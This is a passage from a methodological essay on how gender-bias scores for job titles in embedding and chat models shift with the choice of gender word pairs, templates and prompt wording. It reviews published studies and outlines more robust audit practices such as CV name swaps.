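When a job's measured gender bias reverses between (woman, man) and (girl, boy), the model may have one underlying gender association for that job, which each pair measures with some error. Or the pairs may measure different associations, because "girl" and "woman" mean different things. A model that places "lawyer" closer to "man" than to "woman", and closer to "girl" than to "boy", could accurately reflect its training text in both cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues' definition of bias fits this second view, because they call a word unbiased only with respect to a stated set of pairs and say that nothing follows about other pairs.

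Changing (she, he) to (She, He) does not change the question, yet Zhang and colleagues found that capitalising the gender words reversed directions about as often, on average, as choosing different words. This is the best evidence for error, because if differences in meaning caused most reversals, choosing different words should reverse directions much more often than capitalising them. The frequency experiments also suggest error. However, the three named jobs in Cohere's model all moved in the same direction, which independent random errors would produce only a quarter of the time. A systematic error, such as a frequency effect, could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't rule out error.

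Several tests could distinguish the explanations:

| Test | Result if the reversal is an error | Result if the pairs ask different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model with other random seeds | Random error: the reversal comes and goes | The reversal remains |
| Make the four gender words equally common in the training text and retrain | Frequency effect: the reversal disappears | The reversal remains |
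| Count how often the job appears near each gender word in the training text | The counts show no reversal | The counts show the same reversal |
| Add (young woman, young man) | No consistent agreement with (girl, boy) | The new pair tends to agree with (girl, boy) |

Du and colleagues in effect ran the first test for static embeddings. Most scores were consistent across seeds, so random training error is probably not the main cause in those embeddings. The second and third tests require access to the training text, so outsiders who study commercial models can't run them. Anyone can run the fourth, because a text embedding model accepts phrases, but a positive result would show only that age matters, not that the model reflects its training text correctly.

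If bias scores from the child words do measure something different, they are of little use to an employer who hires only adults. They would matter more for a tool that recommends careers to schoolchildren.

### What two-sided pairs leave out

Gender pairs cannot show how a model represents people who are neither women nor men. Antoniak and Mimno warn that reducing gender to two extremes can distort a researcher's view of the data. A job gets a score of zero whether its similarity to both "she" and "he" is 0.40 or 0.10, and its similarity to "they" does not affect the score.

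"They" is hard to add as a third word because it usually refers to several people, and on its own it doesn't show a model that the tester means one person. A sentence such as "They are a nurse" makes the singular meaning clear, but it also differs from "She is a nurse" in its verb. In Dutch, "zij" can mean "she" or "they", so Klein and colleagues left it out when they learned their gender direction.

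If "man" partly means a human being in general, any job title may lean male simply because it describes a human being. A tester can check this by scoring a neutral noun such as "person" with the same gender pair and comparing the job's score with the noun's.

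## Why can a benchmark with a single wording mislead?

A benchmark with a single wording gives each job one score and no indication of how much that score depends on the wording. Readers can therefore mistake an effect of word choice for a property of the model, or miss a bias that other words would have revealed. Model rankings have the same weakness. A fixed wording also makes it easy to get a desired result by choosing the words or adjusting the model to them. A small p-value doesn't rule out any of these errors. Putting the words into sentences adds another choice that can change the result.

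Much of the evidence on rewording comes from tests that measure chat models' text answers rather than vectors. Those answers also depend on the model's safety training and on how it interprets the question. The tests show how wording can change a test's conclusion, but their percentages don't apply to embedding models.

### When one direction passes for a fact about the model

A test with one gender pair can show that a model places "accountant" closer to "man" than to "woman", but that isn't enough to support the broader claim that the model associates accountants with men. In Cohere's model, "accountant" is closer to "man" than to "woman", but it is also closer to "girl" than to "boy", so a test that used only the second pair would seem to show the opposite association.

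The overall figure can stay the same even when many individual results change. Suppose a benchmark puts 60 of 100 jobs on the male side, and a second pair of gender words reverses 24 of the 100, which is about the rate in the Google News embedding. If 12 jobs move each way, the male side still has 60 jobs, and comparing the totals would not reveal the reversals.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) found something similar in chat models. The study asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements, using five questions with the same meaning. The answer changed at least once for 274 of the 1,600 model-statement pairs (17.1%), although the models' overall ranking was nearly the same for four of the five questions.

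Some of those changes were random, because chat models sometimes answer an identical question differently, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. For 320 of the combinations, Gan and colleagues asked the same question three times, and 6.3% of the answers changed. With three different wordings, 10.5% changed, averaged over the ten ways of picking three of the five wordings. The difference is 4.25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 7.47. Rewording therefore has an effect beyond repetition, but repetition alone produced about 60% as many changes. Embedding models have practically no noise of this kind, so it can't explain their reversals.

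### When a null result passes for absence of bias

Small tests can miss large associations. In a WEAT with 16 target words, an effect size must reach about 0.85, out of a maximum of 2, to be significant at the 5% level (calculated with the usual t-test approximation). This is why GPT-2's association of men with science, at 0.81 after whitening, was not significant.

*Unified Work Embeddings* has an example from job matching. Besides its main model, the study tested four variants that differ in how they compute the similarity of two texts:

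| How the variant compares two texts | Engineering and arts job titles | Career and family words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between averaged vectors | 1.51 | 0.34 (not significant) |
| Best match for each token | 1.56 | 0.45 |
| Weighted matches, one side averaged | 1.50 | 0.39 |
| Weighted matches between all tokens | 1.48 | 0.50 |

All the other effect sizes are significant at the 1% level. An auditor who tested only the first variant, and only with career and family words, would have found no significant gender bias, even though the model strongly associates engineering titles with men relative to arts titles. The difference between 0.34 and 0.39 is also too small to show that one variant is biased and another is not.

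The form of a question can also produce a null result. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked chat models about people in two ways. The model either judged a single person, for example whether a school should hire Mary as a mathematics teacher, or had to choose between Mary and James. Neither version gave any information about merit. The researchers scored how much more often a model favoured one group than the other, from −1 to 1, where 0 means equal treatment and either extreme means the model always favoured the same group.

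In a benchmark about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.77 in favour of women when it had to choose between people, and a gap of about zero when it judged them separately. One likely reason is that a model judging people separately can say yes to both Mary and James, which gives a gap of zero even if it prefers one of them. Most of the ten main models had larger gaps when they had to choose, in all five benchmarks.

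A score can also be close to zero because the model's outputs hardly vary. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, studied geographic bias in decision models, which assign probabilities to a list of possible answers instead of writing text. They asked each model to rate the average intelligence of the people in various places from 0.0 to 9.9, and computed

bias = correlation of the ratings with infant mortality × average spread of the ratings × (share of questions answered)²

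Infant mortality stands in for poverty, so a negative score means the model rates people in poorer places as less intelligent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored close to zero because it rated almost every place about 5. But the small differences between its ratings still correlated with poverty. On a sample of 500 places identified only by coordinates, the correlation was −0.48, compared with −0.75 for another model, Jev-1.14. By the formula, Luna's bias on that sample is about a tenth of Jev's, even though its correlation is nearly two thirds as strong.

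An embedding model whose similarities fall in a narrow band may give every job a bias score within 0.01 of zero and still put the jobs in a stereotyped order. Software that ranks candidates by similarity uses that order, so small differences can matter.

### When another wording reorders the models

A buyer comparing models needs their order more than their exact scores, and in chat models the order is steadier. In Gan and colleagues' test, rewording the question changed each model's rate of stereotyped answers by 5 to 14 percentage points. But for four of the five wordings, at most one of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models was in a different order from the ranking based on all five. If a wording makes every model agree more readily, all the scores rise but the order stays the same.

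The fifth question reversed four pairs, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Across the five questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth place, while GPT-OSS 20B always had the lowest rate. Larger changes to the test had larger effects. When Gan and colleagues put the same 200 statements into the formats of four well-known benchmarks, 9 of the 28 pairs reversed at least once. Sampling error is unlikely to explain five of those reversals.

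On average, a simulated audit that used a single template for all 200 statements missed a model's score across 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points and put 20.6% of the pairs in the wrong order. These figures overstate the effect of wording alone, because the templates also varied the task, the tone and the model's assigned role.

Gomes, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaBBQ*, tested chat models on stereotypes common in Bangladesh, using questions about two people that the accompanying text doesn't answer. The correct response is "unknown". The bias score is the share of questions that a model gets wrong, multiplied by how strongly its guesses favour the stereotyped answer, so a positive score means that it tends to follow the stereotype. They used three wordings of the instructions:

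| Model | Language | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | English | 0.475 | 0.315 | 0.264 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Bangla | 0.402 | 0.141 | 0.311 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bangla | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.106 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 0.290 | 0.260 | run failed |
| Qwen3-8B | Bangla | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.132 |

Every score is positive, but comparisons between models and between languages are less stable across wordings. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B appears to be the least biased model with the first wording and the most biased with the second. This reversal is weak evidence that wording matters, because Gomes and colleagues ran most of the Qwen tests for wordings 2 and 3 on a different system. GPT-4.1-mini is a better example because it ran on the same service throughout. It is less biased in Bangla than in English with the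 first two wordings, but more biased in Bangla with the third. One wording also includes an instruction to use only the context, which nudges the models towards answering "unknown", so the three wordings aren't exactly equivalent.

Rankings of embedding models are probably less stable than this, because raw bias scores also depend on the scale of each model's similarity scores, as in the nine-model comparison.

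### Choosing words to get a wanted result

The reversal for "door" and "curtain" mentioned earlier comes from a set of tests that Ethayarajh and colleagues built to show how easily a tester can manipulate WEAT. They compared two objects at a time, using a single gender word on each side, and picked the gender words to produce a different verdict each time. A positive statistic means that the first object is more associated with the first gender word, relative to the second object. Here are two of their three examples:

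| Objects | Gender words, in order | Test statistic | p-value | Verdict according to WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 0.0 | Door is more male |
| Door, curtain | girlish, boyish | −0.042 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| Door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 0.0 | Door is more female |
| Bowtie, corsage | masculine, feminine | 0.017 | 0.0 | Bowtie is more male |
| Bowtie, corsage | woman, masculine | −0.071 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
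| Bowtie, corsage | girly, masculine | 0.054 | 0.0 | Bowtie is more female |

The pairs (woman, man) and (feminine, masculine) both look reasonable, but they give opposite results for the door. A careful reader would reject some of the other tests, because "girly" and "masculine" are not counterparts and no serious benchmark would pair "woman" with "masculine".

For about three quarters of the 320 jobs that Zhang and colleagues scored, at least one standard gender pair made the job look male and at least one other made it look female. A critic and a vendor could therefore report opposite biases for the same job, each using a published pair and no unusual words.

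A researcher can skew a benchmark's score through the choice of gender words without being dishonest. After getting a surprising result, the researcher may suspect the words, try another pair and keep the result that makes more sense. Each step seems reasonable, but the published score then partly reflects what the researcher expected to find. Readers can't detect this from the paper unless it lists every pair the researcher tried.

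### Why a small p-value does not help

The p-values in the table show only whether the statistic is positive, even though they look decisive. With one object on each side, the permutation test has two possible assignments, the original and the swapped one, and swapping changes the sign of the statistic. If the original statistic is positive, neither assignment gives a larger value, so p is 0. If it is negative, the swapped assignment does, so p is 0.5.

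The "inconclusive" verdicts depend on the order in which the tester listed the words. Listing "boyish" before "girlish" would change −0.042 to +0.042 and p from 0.5 to 0, and the door would be "significantly" more male. Many permutation tests count the original assignment among those that produce a result at least as large as the observed one. Under that rule, the smallest possible p-value here would be 0.5, so none of the results would be significant.

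Adding target words solves this problem but not the one with gender words. If the targets are jobs, the test shuffles only the jobs, so a small p-value means that a random division of the jobs would rarely give a gap this large. It doesn't show what would happen with other gender words.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the average bias scores of two groups of jobs differ by 0.02 when averaged over all sensible gender pairs, but the gap varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.02. Within each group, the jobs' scores have a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error that comes from the choice of jobs is then

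√(2 × 0.03² / n)

where n is the number of jobs in each group. With 8 jobs per group it is 0.015, and with 200 it is 0.003. The larger test would find a gap of 0.02 highly significant. However many jobs it includes, though, about one gender pair in six would give a gap in the opposite direction. With 200 jobs per group, about one pair in ten would give a significant result in the wrong direction. Adding jobs to a benchmark that has only one gender pair makes it more confident without making it more reliable.

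Ethayarajh and colleagues also call WEAT's notion of statistical significance "disingenuous". They argue that whether an association in a static embedding is real or accidental depends on how often the words appear together in the training text, which can't be determined from the vectors alone. A score could be based on ten shared appearances or on ten thousand, which would be stronger evidence. They therefore attach no significance test to their own measure, RIPA.

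### Sentences add a choice

Text embedding models learn from sentences, so a bare word is an unusual input. Testing words in sentences addresses that, but the result can still mislead because the tester has to choose the sentences too. Zhang and colleagues got 120 scores for "professor" by combining different gender pairs, word forms and formulas. With five possible templates for the job and five for the gender word, there would be 3,000.

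The template can also contribute to the score. Suppose, as a simplification, that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part t from the template and a part w from the job title. Ignoring the rescaling to length 1, the bias score is

(t + w) · (f − m) = t · (f − m) + w · (f − m)

The term t · (f − m) is the template's own gender lean, which is the same for every job. If one template adds 0.02 to every score and another subtracts 0.02, every job whose own part of the score lies between −0.02 and +0.02 will lean female under the first template and male under the second. Real models combine words in more complicated ways, so a template can also affect some jobs more than others.

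Some models expect a "query:" or "passage:" label, which is also part of the text and so could shift scores in the same way. How much it shifts them for job titles seems to be an open question.

May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test in 2019. *Unified Work Embeddings* took male sentences from it such as "The sons are there." and "A male is a person.", and female ones such as "The girls are there." and "These are sisters." The rest of each sentence adds little meaning, but somebody still chose the gender words, which differ in age, family role and number as well as gender.

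Using sentences can also make a result look more certain than it is. In this test the gendered sentences are the targets, so the permutation test shuffles them and keeps the job titles fixed. An effect size of 0.39 needs roughly 140 or more target sentences to be significant at the 1% level (again a calculation). If those come from eight words per gender, as in Caliskan and colleagues' lists, each word appears in about nine sentences. The test treats "The girls are there." and another sentence about girls as separate observations, although both mostly reflect the same word. The p-value is then probably too small, as it was when Yadav compared millions of overlapping pairs of biographies.

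In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates Is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh made the general case against relying on templates. Wongso and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the results of template-based tests can change even when an edit preserves the meaning.

### Tuning a model to a published wording

Once a benchmark's wording is public, a developer can remove the measured bias without removing much of the bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues analysed the standard method, which subtracts from each job's vector its component along the difference between the gender words. If b is that difference rescaled to length 1, the new vector is

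w′ = w − (w · b) b

Since w′ · b = 0, every job now scores zero with that gender pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, this is equivalent to training on text with no bias, but only for the pairs used.

What remains for a second pair follows from the angle between the two pairs. If c is the second pair's difference vector, also of length 1, the job's new score is

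w′ · c = w · c − (w · b)(b · c)

A benchmark that uses only one gender pair can give a perfect score to a model that still shows bias when measured with another pair. In the Google News embedding, the average cosine between two gender pairs' difference vectors is 0.5. Suppose "nurse" scores +0.10 with both of two such pairs, and the first pair's direction is then removed from the job vectors. "Nurse" now scores zero with the first pair but 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05 with the second, so half of the measured bias remains. For job vectors that point in random directions, the scores with the second pair keep 87% of their original spread, and five jobs in six still lean toward the same gender.

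There is less evidence that developers have tuned models to particular bias tests. Wongso and colleagues looked for such tuning by rewording a published test of geographic bias, since a tuned model would look unbiased only with the original wording. They rewrote the introduction, paraphrased the topics, replaced the rating scale with one from 1 to 5, and reversed the original scale. GPT-6 Luna seemed the most likely to have been tuned because its scores were near zero. With place names as input, its correlation between intelligence ratings and infant mortality was −0.62 in the original wording, the strongest of the five wordings, and came close to zero only with the reversed scale. Tuning to the published wording would have produced the opposite pattern. Rewording also changed how often the model refused, from 10% of the questions about intelligence to 61% in one case, so a benchmark that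 ignores refusals could still give a misleading score.

A model might also respond to the general style of a bias test without anyone having tuned it to a specific one. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested six language models on pronouns for people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. Some prompts mentioned gender and some did not, and some contained an explicit instruction. They measured the change between two prompts as

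½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they")

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other pronouns. The average was about 0.5 for most models. Prompts that looked more like a gender test produced more "they" and less "he", while the effect on "she" varied. When Gao and Kreiss edited the prompts of two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

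Part of this effect is unsurprising because the edits changed the question, from asking for "the word" that comes to mind to asking for "the gendered pronoun". The consistent move towards "they" is more surprising, since a request for a gendered pronoun might be expected to reduce the use of "they". Gao and Kreiss suggest that models learn different patterns from texts about bias than from ordinary writing, and stress that this can happen without a model knowing that it is being tested. If an embedding model also learned such patterns, which is possible, a template that mentions gender would poorly predict how the model handles an ordinary CV.

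### Results that survive rewording

Many results keep the same direction when the wording changes. All the valid scores in *BanglaBBQ* were positive, and Jev-1.14 rated poorer places lower on intelligence with every wording (correlations between −0.72 and −0.90). Marcuzzi and colleagues tested some of their chat models with 54 versions of the same prompts. The results varied less when the models reasoned step by step before answering, especially when they had to choose between two groups. Reasoning also increased the bias. On a benchmark of stereotypes from Reddit, the ten main models' gender gaps ranged from −0.03 to 0.22 without reasoning and from 0.51 to 0.82 with it.

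Most of these stable results are large compared with the variation between wordings. GPT-4.1-mini's three English scores in *BanglaBBQ* average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so the average is about three standard deviations from zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the average is only two standard deviations from zero, and a fourth wording could plausibly have given a score near zero. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, but a bias that is large relative to this variation can change a lot in size and still keep its direction.

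Most of these results are also averages over many items. Gomes and colleagues averaged over 372 templates, and Wongso and colleagues used 500 places. Changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average, as they did in Gan and colleagues' ranking. Changes in a single job's bias score can't cancel out this way, and for many jobs that score is close to zero.

A stable result can still be wrong about what it measures, as the uniformly female scores in Llama-2-70b probably were.

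## Which wordings, if any, predict what a system does in use?

Nobody appears to have shown that any particular gender pair predicts how a hiring or search system treats women and men. The closest positive result is that a score can follow a system's behaviour closely if the tester takes both the gender words and the job words from the task itself. Agreement between wordings can't settle the question, because ten gender pairs could all put "coach" on the male side of a newspaper embedding because of the sports pages. The tester needs to compare the scores with something outside the embedding, and researchers have tried words of known gender, labour statistics, the behaviour of finished applications, and realistic text.

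### Words of known gender

Zhang and colleagues checked their ten gender pairs against two lists. One has 26 animal names, half female and half male, such as "hen" and "rooster". The other comes from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire of traits considered socially desirable for women (such as "compassionate") or for men (such as "assertive"). The second list has 58 words, including related forms such as "assertiveness".

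The table shows the results for direct bias in the Google News embedding. The animal counts are calculated from the published kappas. Guessing would get about 13 right for the animals and give a kappa of 0 for the traits.

| Gender pair | Animal names right, out of 26 | Agreement on traits (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| (mother, father) | 16 | 0.45 |
| (gal, guy) | 19 | 0.39 |
| (her, his) | 18 | 0.37 |
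| (she, he) | 20 | 0.35 |
| (herself, himself) | 20 | 0.14 |
| (woman, man) | 20 | 0.07 |
| (daughter, son) | 17 | 0.03 |
| (female, male) | 14 | 0.01 |
| (Mary, John) | 20 | −0.03 |
| (girl, boy) | 20 | −0.08 |

The pair (woman, man) is among the best for animals but hardly better than guessing for traits, while (mother, father) is the best for traits and the second worst for animals. RIPA and the neighbourhood measure give almost the same trait result for each pair, so the choice of formula doesn't explain the difference between the pairs.

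This doesn't mean testers should switch to (mother, father). Many of the female traits, such as "affectionate", "gentle" and "tender", fit the care of children, so the pair may do well because it conveys a family role as well as gender. With jobs, the same family role could make "paediatrician" look female, whoever does the work. The ranking of the pairs is also uncertain. The 58 words are forms of only 26 traits, and if each trait counted once, guessing would produce kappas with a standard deviation of about 0.2. (mother, father) leads (she, he) by much less than that.

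The lists probably cause some of the errors. "Lion" and "dog" are listed as male animals, but people use both words for either sex. The trait list records stereotypes from the 1970s, but the news articles are much more recent.

Testing a pair on words whose gender is known is more useful for rejecting the pair than for choosing it. The pair (female, male) barely separates hens from roosters in this embedding, which is a good reason not to use it there to measure job bias. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a pair is suitable. The pair (gal, guy) does fairly well on both lists, yet its results for jobs changed almost at random when Zhang and colleagues capitalised the two words.

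### Labour statistics

Caliskan and colleagues used eight female words and eight male words to score jobs, and found a correlation of 0.90 between those scores and women's share of 50 occupations in government records. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) list the words in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the same study. The female words are "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter". The embedding had no vectors for phrases, so the researchers shortened titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and left out titles they couldn't shorten. Scores from the same 16 words also had a correlation of 0.84 with how often 50 first names used by both sexes, such as "Kelly" and "Jordan", belong to women.

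Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used 20 female and 20 male words, including plurals and words for relatives such as "aunt" and "nephew", and averaged each set into one vector. In the Google News embedding, the job scores had a correlation of about 0.68 with women's share of each job on a log scale. Jobs with about equal numbers of women and men scored close to zero, which a correlation alone wouldn't show. Garg and colleagues also tested embeddings of American texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990, and found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women throughout. A score of −0.05 on their scale, for example, corresponded to a workforce about 12% female.

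The two studies used different embeddings, job lists and formulas as well as different numbers of gender words, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.68 doesn't show that eight words work better than twenty. Both figures come from pooled lists, so they don't help a tester choose between (woman, man) and (girl, boy).

A wording can match labour statistics closely overall and still be a poor guide to the direction of a single job. Suppose that two wordings each have a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of jobs, and that their errors are unrelated. Their scores then have a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 with each other. If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the arccosine formula used earlier implies that the two wordings give opposite directions for 20% of jobs. If each wording's correlation with women's share is 0.68 instead, the figure is 35%.

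#### Is an accurate association a bias?

The embedding's scores matched people's beliefs about jobs more closely than women's actual share of those jobs. For some of the jobs, Garg and colleagues also had crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each job with women or men. These ratings explained 66% of the variation in the scores, while women's actual share explained 41%. In a regression with both, only the ratings remained significant.

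An accurate association, such as the female score for "nurse", can still be unwelcome in a tool that ranks applicants. I would therefore use a match with labour statistics to judge the measure, not the model. A match shows that the gender words pick up something real in the training text. If a developer had removed gender from the job vectors, the match would disappear, and an employer might well prefer that model.

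### Behaviour in applications

The most direct standard is what a finished system does. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues built two kinds of system on word2vec and fastText embeddings. One kind works out whom a pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution. They measured its bias with WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." They compared the system's accuracy on sentences that fit job stereotypes with its accuracy after the pronouns' gender was swapped. The other kind detects hate speech, and they compared its accuracy on posts aimed at different groups, such as women and men.

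Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then made the embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, and checked whether WEAT effect sizes and the systems' behaviour changed together. The two mostly did not. Coreference showed a moderate correlation with word2vec but none with fastText, and English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. The choice of embedding method could also reverse a system's bias. Before any modification, precision with fastText was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for that aimed at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower. The researchers advise testing applications directly.

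#### A reply with matched words

The WEAT lists in that experiment, which contrast careers, mathematics and science with family and the arts, did not match WinoBias, which is about job titles. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) repeated the comparison on 45 embeddings with words taken from the tasks. For coreference, these were the job titles in WinoBias, with "she" and "her" against "he" and "him". The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the systems' gender bias.

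| Task | Words from the task | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

The coreference result is the best evidence that the right words can make a score predictive, but Katô and Miyao changed both the words in the score and the words they used to raise and lower the bias. For the first column they altered the associations between pronouns and the WinoBias jobs. For the second they altered those between the WEAT words, which may have barely changed the associations that matter for coreference. The high correlations show that deliberately changing how close "she" is to particular jobs changes both the matched score and the system's behavior, but not that the score could predict which of several unmodified models will behave worst.

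A WEAT score of zero also doesn't mean that the system is fair. When the score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was still about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences. For this reason, Katô and Miyao warn against replacing tests of behaviour with WEAT. They suggest that hate speech detection is hard to predict because a hateful word doesn't always make a post hateful, so the system has to consider more than single words. Ranking CVs seems closer to hate speech detection than to coreference in this respect.

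Studies of language models also suggest that the relationship between internal bias measures and behaviour depends on how bias is measured. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset. When the researchers computed the internal measure on WinoBias instead, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). The survey *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares several internal measures with bias in classifying professions from real biographies. Some, including a variant of WEAT, correlated strongly with that bias, and others more weakly. The comparison used only five models, though, so a correlation had to reach about 0.88 to be significant. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) says the literature increasingly treats bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

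None of this work isolates the effect of the choice of gender pair. Pronouns are an obvious choice for coreference because the system has to resolve them. No one has tested whether (woman, man) would work as well there, or (girl, boy) much worse.

### Ranking CVs

A CV rarely contains the word "woman" or "girl". A first name is a much more common sign of gender, so tests of CV retrieval usually vary names. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), researchers added names to CVs that had none and examined how embedding models ranked the CVs. They had 100 first names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They gave every candidate the surname Williams, following Wilson and Caliskan (2024), so that only the first name varied.

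Their design also includes a baseline that most word-pair tests lack. They replaced names within a group as well as across groups, for example one White woman's name with another's. They also swapped random characters and turned line breaks into spaces. Suppose that replacing women's names with men's changes 9 of the top 100 CVs, and replacing them with other women's names changes 8. Most of the first effect would then come from the model's sensitivity to any change of name rather than from gender bias. The capitalised gender pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested are the closest equivalent to this baseline for single words.

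Training an embedding model for a particular task can change its bias, and a word test run only on the original model would miss that change. In *ConFit v2* (2025), researchers trained a model to match CVs with jobs, once on CVs without gender and once with the candidates' gender put back. Adding gender widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, or by about 6% with a training method that used harder examples of unsuitable matches. Gender was added to only about 15% of the CVs, because candidates chose whether to give it. The researchers attribute much of the effect to imbalance in the data, in which men outnumbered women by 72% to 28%.

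A system can also pick up gender from text that contains no gender words. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) examines nine text embedding models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, in a system that scores candidates from their biographies. All nine encoded substantial information about gender, and deleting the explicit cues did not fully remove it. The remaining cues are presumably details such as specialities and interests that differ between the women and men in the data. A bias score for the word "surgeon" does not measure how much the system relies on these cues.

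### A new measure with a strong claim

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, claim high predictive validity for a measure of associations inside language models. RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. The tester puts a word into a template such as "These words are associated: ___ and" and records the model's score z for each word on a fixed list of possible continuations. The scores become probabilities that add up to 1 over the list:

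p(v) = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z) over the list)

If the list contains pleasant and unpleasant words, the average probability of the pleasant ones minus that of the unpleasant ones measures how strongly the model associates the tested word with pleasantness.

To test the claim, Hodel and colleagues asked the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate 398 words for pleasantness and compared its ratings with RPAM's scores. They also compared RPAM's scores with two other models' classifications of whether film reviews were positive. The last column shows how well existing human ratings of the same words and reviews matched the models' answers.

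| Model and task | Measure of agreement | RPAM | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, words | Rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | F1 score | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 trained on film reviews | F1 score | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The human ratings did at least as well as RPAM in every test. On the word task, ratings from 1986, long before the model existed, predicted its answers better than RPAM, which measures the model itself. RPAM scores and the models' answers evidently both reflect ordinary human judgements about what is pleasant. To be useful in an audit, RPAM would also have to detect cases where a model departs from those judgements, and these tests don't show that it can.

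The claim has little bearing on job bias in embedding models, because none of the three tests of behaviour involves gender or jobs, and text embedding models don't normally produce the next-word probabilities that RPAM needs. RPAM's results also depend on the wording of its template. In GPT-2, its correlation with human ratings of word similarity was 0.57 with one template and 0.74 with another, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier method. Hodel and colleagues had developed both templates using GPT-2, checking them against human associations.

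### Real biographies

Yadav's audit of hiring models used 99,000 real biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, covering 28 professions, instead of single words. The six models were LaBSE, the base version of E5, and four E5 models with further training. Two of those four were trained to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant, and the other two were trained by distillation. The audit measured the average similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession, where a lower average means more bias.

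After overlapping pairs produced a false p-value, Yadav compared the models profession by profession. The distilled version of base E5 scored 0.18 lower than the original, and it scored lower for all 28 professions. The p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁹, the smallest the test can produce with 28 professions. The version trained to classify pairs scored 0.01 lower, which was not significant.

The result for the distilled model looks about as solid as a result can be, yet this is the difference that became unstable, and sometimes reversed, after centring. The measure itself explains how this can happen. Let m be the average vector of the men's biographies in a profession and f the average vector of the women's. As Yadav points out, the average similarity equals m · f. Now let c be the midpoint between m and f, and d the difference m − f. Then

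m · f = ‖c‖² − ‖d‖² / 4

Only the second term depends on the difference between women and men. The first depends on how tightly the profession's biographies cluster as a whole, so a model that spreads all its vectors more widely will look more biased even if d stays the same. Correcting the p-value couldn't fix this, because the fault was in what the score measured. A better test would report ‖d‖ separately, relative to the spread of the individual biographies.

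Even d can reflect more than gender bias, because women and men in the same profession may have different specialities or careers, and their biographies should then differ. A name swap avoids this problem because the rest of the text stays the same. Yadav also did not measure rankings, so the audit does not show whether the distilled models would treat applicants differently.

### Choosing a standard for the purpose

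A historian who uses embeddings to study attitudes can reasonably judge gender words by how well the scores match labour statistics from the period. Surveys of what people believed would be a better benchmark where they exist, since Garg and colleagues found that scores follow stereotypes more closely than employment. The historian needs embeddings that reflect society accurately, so a model with its gender associations removed would be useless for this purpose.

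For a company that ranks applicants, the best available test is to swap male and female names in real CVs, match the CVs against real job advertisements, and compare the changes in the results with those from swapping names of the same gender. The company should run this test on the finished system, after any training on its own data. It should also check cues other than names, because a ranking can stay the same when "Emily" becomes "Greg" and still favour careers more common among men.

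Word pairs take less work to test than CVs, and can help before a system exists or later, when looking for the cause of a problem. A tester who uses them should first discard pairs that fail on words of known gender, and then choose words that the application will process. If the word scores and the CV test give different results, the company should act on the CV test, because the rankings are what affect applicants.

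## How can a bias test be made robust to wording?

A bias score always depends on the gender words used to compute it. To measure how much the wording matters, a tester can score every job with a sample of gender word pairs instead of one, and then claim only what holds across many pairs. The tester can use generalizability theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to work out how many pairs a given claim needs.

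### A procedure in six steps

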